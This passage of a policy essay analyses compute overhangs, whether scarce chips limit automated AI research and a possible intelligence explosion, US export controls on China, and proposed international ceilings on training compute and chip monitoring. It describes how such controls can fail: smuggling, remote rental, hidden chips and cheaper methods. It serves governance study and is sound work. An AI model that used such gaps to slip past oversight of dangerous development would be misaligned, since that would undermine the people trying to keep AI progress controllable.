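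Suppose developers know how to build a human-level AI but are waiting for a large enough computer. The first such computer runs a single copy at great expense, and outsiders can see it coming. If total AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, and methods stay the same, going from one copy to a million takes 11 to 12 years. But if developers work out the software only after those years of hardware growth, they could run a million copies almost immediately.

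Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organization, similarly argued that by the time someone designs the software, there may be enough hardware to run it much faster than a human thinks.

The reassuring half of this argument is weaker for modern AI, because training a model takes so much more compute than running a copy of it. If xAI trained Grok 4 in a hundred days, the chips averaged about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At the same efficiency, they could run about 700,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each writing 100 tokens a second. A company that waited years for enough chips to train a human-level AI could therefore run a very large number of copies as soon as training ended.

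Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large a workforce of automated researchers could be today. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as current models, and nobody knows whether it would.

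### How an overhang turns scarcity into a hazard

A compute overhang can grow when factories produce more chips or when researchers find ways to do more with the same number. Some writers use the term more narrowly to mean the gap between the compute used by the first human-level AI and the smaller amount that better designs would need.

A limit on compute can become dangerous if it creates an overhang. If governments restricted the size of training runs for three years while factories kept making chips, the world's AI compute would increase 36-fold at 3.3-fold annual growth. When the restriction ended, developers could make three years' worth of increases in one step, and nobody would have experience with the systems in between. A chip shortage does not create this problem, because no stock builds up, but the shortage can still end suddenly if someone finds a method that needs far fewer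 chips.

An overhang can exist even when every data center is busy, because developers can move chips to other models when they restrict work on one, and can presumably move them back just as quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra models after preliminary evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the Astra models' share of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what they lost.

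### Altman's argument for building AGI sooner

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for building AGI early. He wrote that the takeoff, the period in which the first AGI gives way to much more powerful successors, was more likely to be slow if AGI came sooner, because there would be less of a compute overhang. He thought a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem empirically and to adapt. He also thought coordination would be easier if AGI came soon.

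The argument for building advanced AI early, while chips are scarce, is serious if hardware grows at its own pace whatever AI developers do. Waiting then adds to the stock of chips that an eventual breakthrough could use. It also leaves researchers less time to study systems that exist, which Altman considered the best way to learn how to make them safe. But building early leaves less time to prepare, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much safety research people can do before they have the dangerous system.

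But developers affect how fast hardware grows. The essay *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argues that Altman's later efforts to expand the chip supply contradict what he wrote in 2023. A larger supply makes AGI possible sooner, but it also increases the hardware available for a takeoff. OpenAI's data centers grew almost tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

The best defense of OpenAI is that a company that uses new chips as they arrive may keep the overhang, the gap between hardware and methods, small. It trains somewhat larger models each year, so the public gets used to them and researchers find problems while the stakes are lower. Serving customers also takes many chips. On this view, the danger comes from hardware accumulating while methods don't improve, and building chips and AGI together avoids it.

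But chips that now serve customers could be switched to running automated researchers, as OpenAI's quick reallocation in August suggests. If the 3.3-fold annual growth has continued, the world has roughly ninety times as much AI compute as when Altman wrote. By his reasoning, a breakthrough now would probably lead to a faster takeoff than the same breakthrough in 2023. His reasoning also supports hurrying for as long as the stock of chips is growing, because a breakthrough this year would always look safer than one next year, however little anyone has prepared.

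### Cannell's argument from the efficiency of the brain

In some accounts of a fast takeoff, an AI doesn't need many chips because it redesigns itself to be thousands or millions of times more efficient and surpasses human intelligence on the hardware it already has. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, argued in a 2022 essay on brain efficiency that physics allows little improvement of this kind. He thinks the brain is already close to the limit of how much computation an ordinary physical device can do with a given amount of energy, once one counts the energy needed to move signals and make them reliable. If he is right, an AI cannot get a millionfold advantage over the brain just by using energy more efficiently.

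A rough comparison is consistent with this. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, it performs 5 × 10^12 operations per joule. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which is within a factor of four of the brain's figure. But the comparison depends on how one counts the brain's operations. With Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 per second, the brain would be about 3,500 times as efficient as the chip.

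Critics disputed Cannell's physics, especially his figure for the minimum energy needed to send a signal along a wire. Even if his figure is right, a limit on efficiency does not limit total power. A gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million human brains, and its owner can connect all its chips to work on one problem.

The brain's efficiency also gives a reason to expect large improvements in software. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as Cotra estimates a brain performs over a lifetime. If the brain is a guide to what is physically possible, software could learn as efficiently as a person does, using a small fraction of today's training compute. If Cannell's argument is right, a sudden leap from better hardware design is less likely, but better learning methods could still produce a large one.

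### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI systems may soon do most of the work of finding better AI methods. Chan and colleagues consider whether this could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which take compute, so millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

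In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff to produce the same research at the lowest cost.

A laboratory might have ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment, hiring ten more people only makes the queue longer, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is zero. The elasticity is higher if the new people can often predict a result without running the experiment, or get the same information from one a tenth the size, because they then partly make up for the shortage of chips.

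When the elasticity is below one, economists call the inputs complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the speed of research however much labor is available. Above one, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling. The usual formula is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the speed of research, K is compute, L is labor and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, with σ the elasticity. The formula gives the two inputs equal weight. If K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, research speeds up as follows:

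| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

With ten times the labor, research goes two to five times as fast at every elasticity except zero. With a thousand times the labor, the speedup varies much more with the elasticity, so we may learn little from early measurements about whether compute will eventually limit progress.

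### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only published estimate for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

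Compute per employee rose steeply, which gave an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58. If this estimate is right, labor can easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips would not by itself stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest training runs, since methods that work in small models can fail in big ones. Under this assumption, the number of such experiments a company can afford matters more than its total FLOP. Training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, so each of these experiments has become more expensive, even relative to wages. Changing only this assumption gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate near zero implies that extra labor would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

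The data can't show which assumption is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This fixes in advance the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second estimate depends on.

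The higher estimate is uncertain too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value under that method could easily be one.

A high elasticity would not be enough for an explosion, because ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues capture both effects in r, the returns to research effort. When r is above one, each improvement expands the automated workforce by more than enough to supply the extra effort the next improvement requires, so progress accelerates. They cite estimates for three areas of AI research with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below one.

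If those central values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before it, starting from 4.5 months. But the estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the gains attributed to research may have needed the larger training runs, as the transformer's did, so r could be lower when compute is fixed.

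### Davidson's case that compute will matter late

Tom Davidson thinks compute is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he responds to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. An elasticity of about that value would limit research on today's chips to at most six times its current speed. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits between two and a hundred times the current speed.

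Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times faster.

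Companies can also get more experiments from the same chips by stopping unpromising ones early or finding algorithms that need less compute. Davidson acknowledges that more efficient algorithms don't help if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. But those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is his best evidence against the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, though growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden the effect.

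Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. Even 0.83 implies a ceiling of about 32 times today's speed, and he argues that limited compute would do little to slow progress until labor had grown by several factors of ten. The table's figures support this for a tenfold increase in labor, where the speeds at 0.83 and 1 differ little. But with a thousand times the labor, the speed at 1 is already three times the speed at 0.83.

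The ceiling also depends on the equal weights in the formula, which Davidson assumes for simplicity. If compute already matters more than labor and has a weight of 0.7, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 drops from 32 to 6. Davidson is tentative about all of this. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. He puts the chance that one happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent.

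Limited compute would keep AI progress slow enough to steer only if it set a very low ceiling on the pace of progress, or if something else slowed progress down. If software progress ran at six times its present speed, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would be responding to twelve years of change at today's pace. Training time could slow progress, since a large run can take three months or more. So could the time AI systems need to get feedback in fields such as biology, where experiments happen in the physical world.

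### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. In May, the agents had still been working fewer hours than the people. The number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly and may become a more important limit as others disappear. Its agents still need supervision. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

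According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had in 2021 through 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

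More output per researcher does not speed up AI progress by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Anthropic then claimed that its Mythos model made its employees four times as productive, and estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would take about ten times that uplift. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critic of the claim guessed that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. Much of this disagreement is about how far limited compute holds researchers back.

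The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the increase to 1.4-fold.

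Anthropic's own assessment was slightly lower. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how large an increase in labor that would imply. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so doubling its rate of growth through software alone requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labor and experimental compute matter equally and the elasticity is one, labor has to increase by the square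 of that factor, or four to nine times.

Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises Cotra's estimate of the current increase in labor to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Cotra considers the match surprisingly good, but it does not show that the elasticity is one. The staff's estimate fits an elasticity of about 0.7, the figure for manufacturing, just as well. At that elasticity, improving methods two to three times as fast would take five to 22 times the labor, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

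Other researchers attribute more of the acceleration to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise in the same proportion, labor accounts for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half.

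If he is right, scarce compute still slows AI progress, and the doubling happened partly because Anthropic could buy more compute. Anthropic could not for long keep increasing its research compute faster than the world builds data centers. The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 doesn't settle the question, since extra compute could explain that too.

### What would settle the question

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor and three uses of compute (running experiments, running AI researchers and training) as separate possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need to know how much a company spends on each to tell which one is limiting its progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this spending, along with measures of how quickly their algorithms improve.

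The most useful evidence would come from experiments that vary either compute or research labor while holding the other fixed. A company could give similar research teams the same AI agents but different amounts of compute, then compare how much their ideas improve the next model. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate how easily labor can replace compute. If compute is the bottleneck, teams given more agents but no more chips should soon stop finding improvements. If labor can replace compute, they should keep finding them, increasingly through small experiments.

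Researchers could test whether small experiments are enough. They could use runs a thousandth the size of a frontier model to predict how much compute a new method will save at full scale, record the forecast, and check it when the company trains the large model. Accurate forecasts would support Davidson, while frequent failures would support the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, especially if small runs missed the most valuable methods.

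Suppose automation next increases the available labor from ten times to a thousand times its old level while research compute stays the same. Under the equal-weight formula, software progress would double at an elasticity of 0.71, increase tenfold at an elasticity of one, and increase about seventyfold at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. We could tell these outcomes apart even with poor data, though by then there might be little time to act on the answer.

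*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

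## Chip scarcity as a means of control

A chip shortage may not keep AI progress slow enough by itself, but a government can create one deliberately. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and several groups have proposed treaties that would limit the size of training runs worldwide. Both are attempts to make premise 2 true.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

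*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people that AI also depends on, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because it requires large facilities. A frontier training run uses thousands of specialized chips in a data center with large power and cooling systems. Sastry and colleagues cite one estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images show most sites of this size, but not which models the chips are training.

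Chips are excludable because whoever has one can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users also can't run different jobs on the same capacity at once. A published algorithm has neither property, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up each chip's speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

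Several steps of the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor can't appear quickly.

Regulators can make good use of these properties only while compute stays scarce. A training run is easy to detect if it needs a hundred megawatts, but not if it fits in an office. Refusing to sell someone chips achieves little if another supplier will sell them, or if the buyer already has enough. If chips were abundant, inspectors could still count them but would learn less about who could train a dangerous model. Controlling AI through chips therefore depends on premises 1 and 3, and on the number of suppliers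 staying small.

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over chips helps a government see what developers are doing, influence who can build what, and enforce rules, though someone still has to write good ones. They do not claim that scarcity makes AI safe, and they write that "governance of compute is not the whole story of AI governance". They say the approach is limited by better algorithms and hardware, and by specialized models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They also warn that controls give targeted countries a reason to build their own supply chains, and they recommend periodically reviewing which technologies the controls should cover.

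### American export controls

From October 2022, selling the most advanced AI chips to China required a license that the American government would refuse by default. The controls define restricted chips by their performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that they also cover chipmaking equipment such as ASML's machines. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a license even for chips it receives outside China.

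President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) reports that he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers and that his administration negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue. The law firm Baker McKenzie dates the corresponding rule to January 15, 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. Its text in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment and requires the recipient to screen out unauthorized remote users.

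Export controls have not fully cut China off from restricted chips. Pensalwar writes that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting chips to China. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, because the controls on physical exports did not cover remote use.

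A new rule tries to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China have required a license. The rule also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

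### How much compute DeepSeek-V3 took

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what a developer could do with modest compute two years after the controls began. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section, with the active parameters as N, gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

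A published estimate for a closely related model supports this result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before DeepSeek's V3, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 took about a sixth as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls almost sevenfold in 21 months, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with this much compute without any unusual breakthrough. Two thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would complete V3's training in about seven weeks. Export controls can't prevent a run of that size if they leave a company with a few thousand good chips.

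Training Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. Export controls are more likely to limit runs on that scale, because a developer needs so many chips at once. V3 is therefore good evidence that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from following closely behind, but weaker evidence about whether they stopped one from taking the lead.

### The hardware gap in late 2026

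Chinese models are still slightly behind American ones. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay, puts the lead of the American frontier companies at six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, similarly puts the research lead at a few months and the compute advantage at about nine to one.

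The difference is larger still between the biggest data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contained. They estimated that it held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

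Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 5 percent if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, as another estimate suggests. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

A site with 7 percent of the leader's capacity can still train large models. If Huawei's chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed in practice, Horinger could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in a little over a day and Grok 4's in six months, but the owner of Colossus 2 could train a much larger model in the same six months.

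Huawei can't easily catch up with Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and think export controls restrict its most important ways of closing the gap. One of its bottlenecks is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but also expects Nvidia to keep increasing the computation it gets from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its domestic supply, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

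### Two ways to read the gap

One reading is that the controls are working. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a sale of three million H200s to China in 2026 would supply computing power that Chinese factories could not match before 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sale would equal about 37 Horingers. If lifting the controls would make that much difference, they must be limiting China's supply of computing power.

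The other reading is that a country with a ninth of the compute is only months behind, so compute can't matter very much. Some of the smallness of the lag comes from measuring it in time, however. Effective compute at the frontier has recently grown about fifteenfold a year, from larger training runs and better methods together. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute is just under nine months behind, and one with a ninth is less than ten months behind:

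ln(7)/ln(15) ≈ 0.72 years and ln(9)/ln(15) ≈ 0.81 years

These figures assume that Chinese training runs are smaller than American ones by the same ratio as China's total compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which would mean a lag of five to six months. The observed lag of six to nine months is about what we should expect if compute matters as much as the scaling laws suggest.

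The same hardware gap would have lasted much longer in a slower field. If compute grew only at the pace of Moore's law and methods did not improve, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute would be more than six years behind. Fast progress reduces the time a government gains by denying someone chips, even if the controls work perfectly.

The size of the lag also depends on how well the controls keep American technology from Chinese companies. In *AI*, a newsletter issue on China's position, Parekh (2026) says these companies stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, the $10 billion of chips in Pensalwar's account would be equivalent to some 320,000 H100s, or four times the figure for Horinger.

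The US government and the American AI companies acted against all three sources in November 2026, which may show how much the leaks mattered. If the lag grows well beyond nine months over the next year or two, they were important, and tight controls can do more than loose ones did. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers were relying more on their own methods and chips. Neither result would show how far behind China would have been without any controls, because American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway.

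The usefulness of chip scarcity also depends on what a government wants to achieve. Parrack considers the compute advantage more important than the research lead because it determines how many AI systems a country can run. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers. More compute also speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

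An advantage in numbers matters for economic and military competition, but it does much less to keep a dangerous capability from existing. If a model with such a capability appeared in the United States, a Chinese company might have its own within a year, and the controls would have delayed it only by that long. Parrack adds that even this delay is unreliable, since a foreign government could close most of the gap overnight by stealing an American model.

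### A worldwide ceiling on training

The short lag is one reason some researchers want an international limit instead of a national one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

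They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The aim is to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, while researchers work out how to make it safe. People could keep using existing models.

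Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with more than three times the compute the limit allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

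Other proposals leave the threshold open or mention a higher one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would use export controls, chip registries and limits inside the chips themselves to halt training above a critical size. They do not fix that size, but they cite 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, as an example from regulatory proposals of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They expect any fixed number to become outdated, and suggest that an expert panel lower it when models reach a given level of performance with less compute.

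The following table shows how long different amounts of training would take at Horinger and on 16 H100s, both at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | At Horinger | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under Scher and colleagues' agreement | 5 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 | Their ceiling | 9 hours | 5 years |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 28 hours | 16 years |
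| 10^25 | Example that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite | 3.6 days | 50 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 6 months | 2,500 years |

A large data center could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a day, so inspectors, not chip scarcity, would have to keep its owner below the ceiling. Scarcity protects the agreement only against people with very few chips, who would need years to reach it.

That protection weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years someone with 16 H100s could reach a capability in under seven months that takes five years today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better methods and let the coalition change the thresholds.

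### Keeping track of the chips

Counting chips is the easiest part of such an agreement to start, but one of the hardest to complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides enforcement into watching the chips in monitored facilities, directing newly made chips to those facilities, and finding the chips people already have. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks would remain feasible if dangerous AI came to need less compute. The supply chain is narrow enough to follow each new chip from the factory, and in the worst case governments could stop production or cut the power to a monitored site.

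They expect the search for existing chips to fail first. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of individual data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the total. A government with legal powers and an intelligence service could find many more. To enforce a low ceiling, it would need to find nearly all of them. If the missing chips are about as fast as H100s, 1 percent of the total could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four hours.

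The task is easier if few countries have large numbers of chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help by concentrating compute, which reduces the number of governments that must take part. They suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement in the short term if strong export controls and very good security for its models preserved its lead. The leaks and the small lag in 2026 make that option look less promising than it did when they wrote in 2024.

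Technology for monitoring chips remotely is not ready. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones treaties most need, such as meters on each chip that count its operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by then, well under the proposed ceiling. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, perhaps within a similar period. Scher and colleagues would avoid some of the delay by giving inspectors continuous physical access to data centers at first, which requires less new technology but much more trust between governments.

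### Barnett's two conditions

In an August 2026 analysis of compute governance that starts from a regime like this one, Barnett gives two conditions for a training ceiling to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters to train, and the models people can train below the ceiling must not be dangerous.

The first condition combines premises 1 and 2 of the argument from scarcity. It can fail if dangerous models need less compute than before, or if too many chips are outside monitored facilities. Distributed training also makes the condition harder to guarantee.

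The second condition is the first half of premise 4, that systems below the line are safe. Barnett makes this stricter by counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. A model that is good at AI research but otherwise harmless would count as catastrophically dangerous. Under this definition, the safe level of training compute may be far below the level at which a model could directly cause a disaster.

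A government could find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, know what each one is doing, and still set the ceiling on training compute too high. A permitted run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP might then produce a dangerous model without anyone breaking a rule. Lowering the ceiling would prevent this only if officials recognized the danger before such a run took place. Barnett doubts that they would get a clear warning, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

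These conditions are much more demanding than what export controls need to preserve a lead. A leak of a few hundred thousand chips reduces an American advantage without eliminating it, but the same chips could be used to exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP many times over.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

All of these proposals are meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, which makes its use much harder to limit.

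DeepSeek-V3 shows why the difference is so large. Training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Using the model takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed can perform in two seconds. Training took as much computation as writing about 4.4 billion such answers.

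The minimum number of chips for running a large model depends more on memory than on speed, because the chips have to hold all the parameters. Barnett puts the largest open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. They can accept this because they consider existing models safe enough to use, but the limit would be too high if a dangerous model of the same size became available.

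A trained model also lacks most of the properties that make chips governable. It is a file, so a thief can copy it without taking the original, and seizing one copy doesn't remove the others. Sastry and colleagues add that the harm a model does may depend little on how widely people use it. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread after the model has run only once.

Scarcity could still help governments control some uses of AI. Barnett allows that if a dangerous task required very long reasoning, only large clusters might be able to do it, and governments could then monitor those clusters.

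Barnett thinks that developing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if its developer never releases it. Training normally leaves many copies of the parameters on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. To keep the model out of use, a government would then have to monitor clusters small enough for a private individual to own.

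## Compute thresholds in law

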